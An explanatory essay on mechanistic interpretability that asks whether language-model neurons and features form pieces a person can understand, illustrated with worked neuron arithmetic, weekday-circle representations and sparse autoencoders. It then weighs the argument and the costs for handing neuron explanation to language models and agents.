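# Whether neural networks divide into pieces a person can understand, and what this means for automating interpretability

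## The parts of a language model and how researchers study them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it. Much of the field depends on whether a person can understand a large model one part at a time. If so, the work can be divided into many small jobs, which a machine could perhaps do. If the parts make sense only together, it is much less clear what it would mean to explain one of them.

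Such a field is needed because developers almost never understand the mechanisms inside the models they train, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Developers design a training process, and that process sets the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Guessing the mechanisms from how a person would do the task is risky. For example, a small model trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

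Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: break it into simpler parts, guess what each part does, then test the guess. Researchers disagree about the first step. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's internal state to the memory of a running program, which a reverse engineer can understand only after dividing it into variables. Networks don't come with labelled variables. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the network's own units are suitable parts, while much of the field has spent years building substitutes for them.

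### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a string of tokens, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine each token's probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and many interpretability researchers think of a transformer the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it.

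The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each made up of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each block computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it. This running list is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own direction in the space of possible lists, and its score is high when the stream points that way.

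Each part only adds to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers contributed. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Because the final stream is a sum, researchers can ask what one part contributed to a prediction, although what each part adds depends on what earlier parts have added.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. For a given token, a head computes how much weight to put on each earlier token, then copies some of the information from those tokens' streams into the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues worked out how heads like this operate in toy models with no MLP blocks, partly because, they said, they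 had had much less success with MLP blocks.

An MLP block works on each token's stream separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 12,288 neurons in each of 36 layers, or 442,368 in all. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts", in which each layer has many small MLP blocks and a router selects a few of them for each token. Most neurons are therefore unused for any given token.

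There is a technical reason to start with neurons rather than the individual numbers in the stream. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior, so no single number in the stream has to mean anything. Rotating the neurons would change the model's behavior, because the MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Olah thinks this encourages meaningful properties to line up with neurons, though he adds that many neurons are hard to understand this way.

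### One neuron, with numbers

Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and at some token they are (2, 1, −1). A neuron of the older, simpler kind has a fixed input vector, say (1, 0, −1). It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results: 2×1 + 1×0 + (−1)×(−1) = 3. It then applies an activation function. The classic one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's activation is 3.

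The neuron also has an output vector, say (0, 0.5, 1). It multiplies this by its activation and adds the result, (0, 1.5, 3), to the stream, which becomes (2, 2.5, 2). If the first sum had been −3, the activation would have been zero and the neuron would have added nothing. (Real models rescale the stream before this step, which does not matter here.) Training fixes both vectors, so only the activation changes from one text to the next.

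Researchers therefore speak of a neuron as reading from the stream and writing to it. A neuron reads one direction, meaning that its activation is large when the stream points along its input vector, and it writes another, which can be related to the first. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the angle between these two directions for neurons in 12 models. Some neurons detect a direction and add more of it ("enrichment"), for example strengthening an existing prediction that the next word is "review". Others detect a direction and reduce it ("depletion"). In all 12 models, enrichment was more typical of the early and middle layers, while the later layers tended towards depletion.

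The models they studied, like most current ones, use a slightly more complicated neuron. It has two input vectors, and so computes two sums, a gate value and an input value. In the common SwiGLU design the activation is

activation = Swish(gate value) × input value, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

Swish is a smoothed ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers slightly below zero. With a gate value of 3 or −3 and an input value of 2 or −2, the four cases come out like this:

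| Gate value | Input value | Swish(gate value) | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 | adds the output vector, strongly |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 | subtracts it, strongly |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 | subtracts it, weakly |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 | adds it, weakly |

A positive gate value opens the gate, and the sign of the input value determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. One neuron can therefore push the model in two opposite directions, and some researchers separately describe the two signs, which they call the neuron's poles.

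Looking only at what makes a neuron fire can also mislead researchers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron raises the score of "John". Its activations are negative, so it raises the score by subtracting its output vector. A machine-written description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John".

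### Features, circuits and ablation

The vocabulary for describing these parts comes largely from work on image networks. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, floppy ears or wheels, and called such properties features. Formally, they used the term for any single number computed from the input. They took features to correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, where a direction can be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several.

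The formal definition is too broad, since the output of a "car or cat" detector is also a number computed from the input. Olah later conceded that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. If a feature must be something a person can put into words, the definition excludes anything the network represents that people have no concept for. He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a representation divides, or as the things that would ideally each get their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Researchers can't use either definition to recognise a feature on sight, and in practice most people use "feature" more loosely to mean a property the network represents.

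A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one such property and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. One InceptionV1 neuron, the standard example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. This hypothesis led researchers to train sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks meant to find units that are closer to monosemantic.

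A circuit is a set of units, and the connections between them, that carry out some behaviour. In InceptionV1, the weights show that one car detector draws on window detectors at the top of its field of view and wheel detectors at the bottom. Olah and colleagues liked circuits because claims about them can be proved wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The units may be neurons or features that a second network has learned. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits in language models using MLP neurons directly.

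Researchers ablate a part of a model by switching it off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and then running the model again. Ablation can show that the model relies on a neuron. Watching the neuron can't show this, because it might fire on every French sentence without anything later in the network depending on it. Researchers look at how the scores of particular words change, or at the loss, a measure of how far off the model's predictions are. To count how many neurons a model needs at once, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, zeroed all but the most strongly activated neurons on each token and measured the rise in loss. A small effect from ablating one neuron is harder to interpret than a large one, because other neurons may be doing the same job. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong.

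### What an interpreter does with one neuron

To study a single neuron, researchers usually start by running the model over a large body of text, recording the neuron's activation at every token, and pulling out the passages where the activation was strongest. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) did this with the open model OLMo-7B, using about 20 million tokens from 45,734 documents. The tool shows the top 16 examples for each of the four sign combinations in the table above.

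Researchers then guess what the passages have in common. This can be hard, as a neuron in the last layer of a model shows. Its output vector points close to the direction for the word "again", and both of its input vectors point close to the opposite direction. Because the two input vectors are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate value and the input value to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive. But 67.7% of activations had a positive gate value and a negative input value, so the neuron mostly subtracted "again". The strongest of these activations came just before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". They report no obvious relation between this pattern and "again", so the idea that the neuron suppresses "again" where another adverb is due is only a guess.

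They found no pattern where both values were positive. One top example was the word "door", and the next was a fragment of "volcanoes". The clear pattern was where both values were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. The strongest examples there were on tokens like "once", where "again" was the correct next word or a plausible one, and the neuron made "again" slightly more likely. This case is the last row of the table, where the gate is nearly closed and the activation is weak, so someone who collected only the largest activations overall would have missed the pattern.

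A guess that fits 16 passages may still be wrong, because the researcher made it up after seeing them. So the third step is to predict the neuron's response to inputs that weren't used to form the guess. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves at many angles and checked that each neuron fired only near its expected angle, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated an image, one detector's response weakened as the next one's grew. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their account of how the detectors work, and it behaved much like the original. For language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge model only the written description of a neuron. The judge has to pick out the passages where the neuron fires, estimate its activation on each token, and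 write new text that activates it.

Last, the researcher ablates or amplifies the neuron and observes how the output changes. Sometimes researchers instead start with a behaviour and look for the neuron behind it. *We Discovered An Neuron*, by clementneo, studies how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the noun that determines which is correct. It uses activation patching, which replaces a neuron's activation on one text with its activation on another. Patching the neurons one at a time identified one largely responsible for predicting "an".

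Amplifying neurons can give more dramatic results. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, the model answered "I am a smallpox virus." It named itself as someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies. But the pushes were very large, with an added vector between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream. The replies therefore show what a neuron's output vector does when it swamps much of the rest of the stream, which may have little to do with what the neuron normally does. The site also used only one prompt, and no person checked the labels.

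These steps take little more than patience, but there are a lot of neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article on image networks, already described tens of thousands of neurons as too much information to show a person. At ten minutes per neuron, one researcher would need about 74,000 hours, or some 37 years of full-time work, to get through Qwen3-8B alone. This is why researchers are so interested in having language models do the work.

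## What counts as a piece a person can understand

Before anyone hands these jobs to a machine, it helps to know what finishing one would involve. At a minimum, a human-sized piece is a part of a network that a person can describe briefly, and whose behaviour the description predicts. People who argue about decomposition, the division of a network's activations or weights into parts to study one at a time, often want more than that. There are at least five tests a part could pass:

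- A person can say in a sentence or two what the part responds to or contributes.
- The description predicts, on new inputs, when the part acts and how strongly.
- A person can understand the part without first understanding the rest of the network.
- A person can write a substitute by hand, put it in the part's place, and lose no performance.
- The part does real work: the network computes with it.

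A part can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a description may be good enough to tell when a neuron fires but vague about how strongly. In tests by Tigges and colleagues, a judge model given only a written description could distinguish a passage where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token estimates of the strong activations were less exact. Using these estimates in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most the method could have undone.

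Being able to understand each part on its own matters because studying parts in combination takes far more work. If each neuron in Qwen3-8B made sense only alongside each of the others, there would be about 98 billion pairs to study. In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected that a neuron would often make sense only in the context of a group of others. Independence is also a matter of degree. Olah notes that a variable in a program ultimately gets its meaning from how the program uses it.

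Replacement is the most demanding test. Christiano thought passing it would be much stronger evidence than anything researchers then knew about neural networks. But partial success is hard to interpret. The hand-coded curve detectors recovered about half the accuracy the image model lost when its own were removed. Christiano pointed out that zeroing a neuron might be so harmful that even a crude imitation of its average behaviour would recover half the lost accuracy.

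The last test is easy to overlook because a part can have an accurate description and still be irrelevant. Lee Sharkey, lead author of *Open Problems*, gives an example in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Researchers might find separate groups of activations for cats in two different positions. If every later step treats both groups just as cats, the distinction is real in the data but plays no part in the network's algorithm.

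### A transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip from an early Atari console while it ran three video games. The chip has 3,510 transistors. Each is a simple switch that anyone can describe, predict and simulate without knowing about the rest of the chip. Removing any one of 1,560 of these transistors stopped all three games from starting.

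These findings do not explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Removing certain transistors stopped only one game, but those transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game. It would therefore be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their function was not directly related to brightness.

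To be useful, a description of a part must include what the part's activity means for the task, whether that is playing a game or predicting text. A transistor seems to pass all five tests when described as "a switch", but that description covers only how the transistor works, and we learn nothing about the program from it. Similarly, the SwiGLU formula perfectly describes how every neuron in a model works, but not what any of them is for. By this standard, the transistor fails the first test. The chip's understandable pieces are registers and adders, each made of many transistors.

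Christiano used the same comparison with transistors to suggest that neurons in powerful systems might have so many uses that "polysemantic" would stop being a helpful word. He said that he would have expected this of existing networks, and that the curve-detector results suggested he was wrong. The analogy is also limited because a transistor has three terminals, while a neuron in a language model takes thousands of numbers as input and so can respond to something much more specific.

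### The Titanic neuron

Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, which raises the question of whether it should be called a Titanic neuron.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a neuron exceeds half its maximum activation on 100 tokens, all about the Titanic. It reaches between a tenth and half of its maximum on another 900 tokens, 500 about other voyages and 400 about steam engines. If a researcher counts only activations above half the maximum, 100% are about the Titanic, but with a cutoff of a tenth, only 10% are. Whether the neuron responds to one thing or three depends on whether "travel in the age of steam" counts as one thing.

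Many researchers use percentiles instead, such as the top 1% of tokens for every neuron. This treats neurons unequally. Far fewer than 1% of tokens relate to the Titanic, so most of the Titanic neuron's top 1% would be weak activations. A neuron for commas, however, might still fire strongly on tokens well outside its top 1%. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron by its own natural range.

Counts of "clean" neurons depend on all of these choices. Cammarata roughly estimates that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In small samples, considering strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but that figure measures something different and uses a different cut-off. The counts also depend on the labelling tool. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated jobs were cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding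 text.

Cammarata thinks that the exact number of things sharing a neuron matters little, and that why they share it matters more. That seems right for understanding any one neuron. But someone labelling neurons in bulk needs to know whether one short description predicts the activations that the network depends on. Ablation can help show which activations the network depends on.

A similar choice arises when researchers replace neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, and the researcher chooses the list's length. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six features, one for each colour and each shape, covers everything, and a blue square activates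 two of them. A list of nine can have a separate feature for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at a time, so it favours the list of nine when the list is allowed to be that long. Every feature on either list has a short, accurate description, but the longer list has 50% more "concepts".

### Concepts without a word

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. English has no ordinary word for it, but anyone who has seen a few pictures of it could recognise it in a new one. A person could therefore predict when a detector for it would respond, even though the detector would fail a strict test of verbal description. It seems reasonable to let examples count as part of a description.

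A familiar label can also hide differences between detectors. The same article reports that GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to prefer ears of different droopiness, length and surroundings. The label "floppy ear" fits all of them, but a person can't use it to predict which one will fire most strongly on a particular dog.

A harder case is an abstraction that people can't recognise even from examples. The network could depend on it, and another network might learn to copy it. But no person could describe it or write a substitute by hand, so it wouldn't be a piece a person can understand, even if it corresponded to a single neuron.

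### Seven days in a circle

Sometimes a single direction is too small to be the piece. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. On an idealised circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right, the coordinates are:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
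|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second direction | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Someone looking only at the first direction can't tell Tuesday from Sunday, or Thursday from Friday. A tilted direction could give each day a different value, but the days sorted by value would jump back and forth across the week.

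Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or are never active together, like breeds of dog. Real activations meet this definition only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a set of activations meets it.

This need not prevent decomposition, because the plane containing the circle can be the piece, with the description "which day of the week it is". A July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, argued that most work in the field could adapt to features with several dimensions with little change. The note put much more weight on whether representations behave linearly, which roughly means that features combine by addition.

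It is less clear how models use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts like "Two days from Monday is", moved the representation of Monday to another day's place on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. The models may count forward by rotating around the circle, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

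Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B instead finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. When they copied the intermediate result from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model answered with the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never with a month. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The circle for the answer only becomes detectable several layers later. This account and the earlier one can both be right if the circle records which day or month the question named and a general adding mechanism does the addition.

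The circle can also suggest a continuous "time of the week" when "one of seven days" is the better description. If the circle represented time continuously, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something like Monday night. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the ring changed it by between one and two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them, once the shift that context gives to all seven days alike was subtracted. Weekdays are discrete anyway, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous concept such as colour would behave differently.

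### Why divide a network at all

Olah argues that people can't understand a large network without dividing it into pieces, because it has too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens, so nobody can understand a language model by checking what it does on each one. There are still too many if we consider only realistic inputs, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. Researchers can study tiny networks, or how a network behaves near a single input, but neither is enough to work out how a large model behaves in general.

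Programmers have the same problem, but they often manage to reverse engineer large programs because code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are such a description too. But a weight means nothing to someone who doesn't know what the activations on either side of it represent, just as "y = x + 5" means nothing without knowing what x and y stand for. Those activations are lists of thousands of numbers, with far too many possible combinations to examine. Olah concludes that they must break into "independently understandable pieces", except in special cases such as attention-only transformers, where researchers can describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

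He thinks coherent variables matter more than modularity, the division of a program into separate routines. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but the thought of a program whose memory has no coherent variables terrifies him.

I think the argument is sound about what people would need in order to understand a large network in full, but it can't show whether trained networks provide it.

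### Whether one division is correct

Olah's preferred definition of features suggests that there is one right list of independent units to find. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units don't split into smaller ones. They trained SAEs with lists of 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then moved features from longer lists into shorter ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction of the layer's activations, so the shorter lists were incomplete. The features in longer lists were not always atomic. When they trained a second SAE to break down the features of the first, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

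They conclude that the length of the list is a subjective choice, which researchers should make to suit the task. Their evidence is only about SAEs, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Neurons are already part of the network, so researchers don't have to choose how many there are, but the Titanic neuron shows that counting a neuron's jobs still involves a choice.

Sharkey, who also worked on that paper, goes further in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, saying that the only ground truth is the original network and that every decomposition loses some accuracy by cutting a continuous object into discrete parts. Researchers accept the loss because they get explanations they can work with. Some divisions are still better than others. If researchers cut too finely, the parts may stop reproducing the network well. Adding features can also make descriptions worse. For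 example, an SAE may have a feature for words beginning with "e". With more features, it may learn a separate one for "elephant", leaving the original to cover every "e" word except that one.

The best division may also depend on the question. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* found that the groups of neurons that best show what an image network detected differ from the groups that best show what would change its output.

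Olah and Sharkey disagree less than they seem to. Olah's argument requires a division that people can use, and there could be several. A program might store a date as a day, month and year, or as the number of days since 1970, and a reverse engineer could understand either. Sharkey's objection is stronger against claims that a model has a certain number of features, or that researchers have explained a certain percentage of them. Such figures mean little unless the researchers also say how finely they divided the concepts and how weak an activation they counted.

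## The argument that small pieces would make interpretability automatable

If a network does divide into human-sized pieces, explaining it becomes a long list of similar small jobs, and it is tempting to conclude that machines could do them. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. What matters in the network divides into human-sized pieces.
2. People can explain one piece and check the explanation.
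3. A machine-learning system can take over a task that is small, repeatable and checkable.
4. Doing the task for every piece is affordable.
5. The explanations of the pieces combine into an explanation of the whole.

Only the first premise is about decomposition. Someone could accept it and still doubt that machines can explain the pieces, or that a million short descriptions would be enough to understand the model.

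### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument in 2021, after Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, called for proposals on interpretability. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, he defended studying tiny parts of networks against the worry that such work would never scale to large models. He thought the bottleneck was that "we almost never have a good understanding of what's going on". Researchers should focus on scale if they had good methods that were merely too slow, but he thought they had no such methods.

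Even in the worst case, Christiano saw a very good chance that researchers could eventually automate the literal steps a person takes to understand a network, and do so efficiently enough for the largest models. He expected to do better than the worst case because researchers learn from each piece they understand, both about how to do the task and about what networks are generally like. People who know how to do the task well might also know how to write an efficient algorithm for it. He also didn't think computing power was likely to be the obstacle. If it were, interpretability would be one of the easiest parts of machine learning to work on, and he would expect extremely rapid progress. He would change his mind if researchers explained many small circuits without the work getting easier and without learning anything general. In 2021, they deeply understood very little beyond low-level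 vision.

Christiano called these off-the-cuff thoughts and said he was not an expert in the area. He did not expect individual neurons to have simple explanations in general. Many might be "complicated messes" involving unfamiliar concepts, and a person could understand only one small aspect of such a neuron's behaviour at a time. Even then, he thought, researchers could try to write algorithms that they fully understand and that achieve the same loss as the network. They wouldn't have to copy the network's design, because they could replace a neuron with any efficient function of the earlier neurons.

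Christiano suggested that whether this is possible may be closely related to whether factored cognition is possible. Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing about the rest, and then combining the answers. To find the contradictions in a long novel, for example, a hundred people might each read a few pages and note the facts in them, and others might compare the notes. Whether every hard problem can be split up this way is an open question, and some proposals for training advanced AI safely depend on the answer. In iterated amplification, which Christiano developed, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that handle the subquestions, and researchers then train a new system to give the combined answer directly.

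For interpretability, the question is whether people can build something as complicated as a trained network by combining parts they understand in ways they understand. Christiano thought even a failure would be useful to research on factored cognition. That research lacked good examples of machine-learning systems that understand important things in ways people can't, and a network that people couldn't interpret would be one.

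Christiano's fallback assumes less than premise 1. The network itself doesn't have to divide into pieces, as long as people can write a program that does and that predicts text equally well. But such a program might not explain the network, because two programs can have the same loss on ordinary text and still behave differently on rare inputs. This difference matters because Christiano fears a model that behaves well on its training data and then does something destructive after release.

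### Finding the pieces and checking them

Premise 1 is about what matters in the network, so we need to know what the descriptions leave out. Qwen3-32B, the open model that Cammarata audited, has 25,600 neurons in each of 64 layers, or 1,638,400 neurons and twice as many poles. Cammarata estimates that about 2–4% of poles, or between 66,000 and 131,000, are not yet understood. Researchers can ignore these poles if they do nothing important, but if they do the model's most sophisticated work, they may contain much of what people want to understand. Christiano similarly worried about projects moving to larger models too soon, because the most interpretable parts get easier to understand while the least interpretable get harder. He thought the hardest parts were, in some sense, where researchers should be aiming.

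One direct test would be to ablate every neuron that lacks a good description and see what the model can no longer do. Average loss alone would not be enough, because it could barely change even if the model lost a rare but important ability.

Tigges and colleagues list three findings that would have counted against neurons as pieces. Single neurons might rarely have had an identifiable role, in which case the real units would be groups of neurons or directions. Each neuron might have responded strongly to inputs too varied for a short description to cover. The descriptions might also have been too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly. Tigges and colleagues report evidence against all three in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though mostly for strong activations.

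Others doubt that any of this makes large models understandable. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought that researchers could explain under 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what Hilton was counting. It could also be consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can be easy to describe even if nobody has yet described it, let alone worked out what it does together with other neurons.

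Some pieces may exist but be too rare to find. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah discusses an SAE that had found 13 million features in a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features. He thought that features rarer than some level might be effectively impossible to find, and compared them to dark matter. Rare features matter less on average, but missing them could still be a safety problem, because a mechanism for behaving badly might operate on very few inputs.

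Rarity also makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. To test a description such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", a person has to check whether the bridge is present when the feature fires (specificity) and whether the feature fires when the bridge is present (sensitivity). They can check specificity by reading passages where the feature is active. To check sensitivity, they have to find passages about the bridge without using the feature, and most text has nothing to do with the bridge. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short passages for each of four concepts, but it did not find enough about the bridge to measure that feature's sensitivity. It found enough text for the other three, and their features did not match their descriptions perfectly. Several features together seemed to represent each broad topic.

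This problem doesn't refute premise 2, but it means that "checked" can refer to very different amounts of work. It would help to know how often two people, working separately, arrive at the same description of a neuron.

### Handing the task to a machine

Premise 3 depends heavily on explanations being checkable. If researchers can score an explanation automatically, they can have a machine write a hundred candidates and keep the best, or train it to get higher scores. Without a score, they can only give the machine human explanations to imitate.

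Several groups already act on this premise. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, argues that language models can do the tedious work of sorting and labelling a model's parts, so that interpretability keeps pace with the models it studies. *Mechanist* (2026) automates more than labelling. A person sets the research objective, and a group of AI agents proposes hypotheses, tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, verifies the results and decides what to try next.

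It is harder to tell whether the machine's explanations are right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studied an agent that designs its own experiments and refines its analysis over many steps. Such agents' explanations are open-ended, can vary a lot from run to run, and often have no known correct answer to compare them with. The agent's explanations appeared to agree with human experts' explanations, but this agreement hid deeper problems with the evaluation. Agreement with experts is weak evidence if the experts could be wrong or the agent could have read their paper.

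People also need a reason to trust an automatic score. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes one such score for image networks. The explanation of a unit is a set of example images, and the test is whether someone could use them to tell which of two new images activates the unit. A program takes the test in place of a person. It measures how similar the new images are to the examples, then uses a fixed rule to turn the similarities into a probability for each choice. The unit's score is the average probability given to the correct choice over many such tests. The main reason to trust the score is that it correlates highly with people's ratings of how interpretable units are.

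So a machine does the scoring, but its scores first had to be checked against human ratings. That check wouldn't work for units that no person can make sense of, because people couldn't rate them usefully. Optimising for the score is also risky, because it only approximates what people want. A description can predict when a neuron fires and still miss what it does, as with the neuron that adds "John".

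Two kinds of evidence would bear on premise 3. Researchers can test a machine's explanation by using it to predict the result of a new experiment on the network. They can also plant a known mechanism in a model and check whether the machine finds it.

### What it would cost

At one hour per neuron, a person would need 1,638,400 hours to explain every neuron in Qwen3-32B, or about 820 working years of 2,000 hours each. In 2025 Goodfire guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If 150 people did nothing else, they would finish in about five and a half years, and few people would still be using the model by then.

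To compare this with the cost of machine explanation, suppose that:

- an hour of a researcher's time costs $100
- a language model reads and writes 100,000 tokens to describe one piece, at $5 per million tokens, or $0.50 in all
- an agent that runs its own experiments uses 2 million tokens per piece, or $10.

These are round numbers chosen for the example, and they leave out the cost of running the model under study. Neurons may also be the wrong pieces to count. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

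| Who explains each piece | Cost per piece | 1,638,400 neurons | 30 million features | 1 billion concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, in one hour | $100 | $164 million | $3 billion | $100 billion |
| A language model, from examples | $0.50 | $0.8 million | $15 million | $500 million |
| An agent, with experiments | $10 | $16 million | $300 million | $10 billion |

A large AI company could afford to pay people to explain a model's neurons, but it would struggle to find enough people to do the work. Using machines removes that constraint and makes the explanations cheap enough to redo for each new model.

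The assumed price matters less than whether each piece can be understood on its own. If researchers had to explain each of Qwen3-32B's 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons, even the $0.50 method would cost around $670 billion. They could avoid most of this cost if only a few connections mattered for each behaviour. There is some hope of this, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits traced with neurons are as sparse as those traced with SAE features.

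People would also have to check some of the machine's work. Suppose a researcher spends an hour on each of 1,000 randomly chosen descriptions, about half a year's work, and finds that 950 are right. The researcher can be fairly confident that between 93% and 97% of all the descriptions are right. But about 82,000 would still be wrong, and the researcher would have identified only 50 of them.

### From pieces to the whole

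The Atari chip, with its simple transistors, is a reason to be cautious about premise 5. In the 2024 Anthropic update, Olah asked how researchers would get to understanding the whole of a very large model, even if they could break it into understandable pieces. He said that a year earlier he would have ranked this problem second only to superposition. SAEs had since made him more optimistic, and he thought researchers could start on the question. He still listed "actually understand the neural network" as a final challenge, after five other hurdles.

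Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations. Amodei writes that Anthropic had found only a few circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions that interact in complex ways. Circuits may also be bigger in larger models. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged, though these are a smaller share of its neurons.

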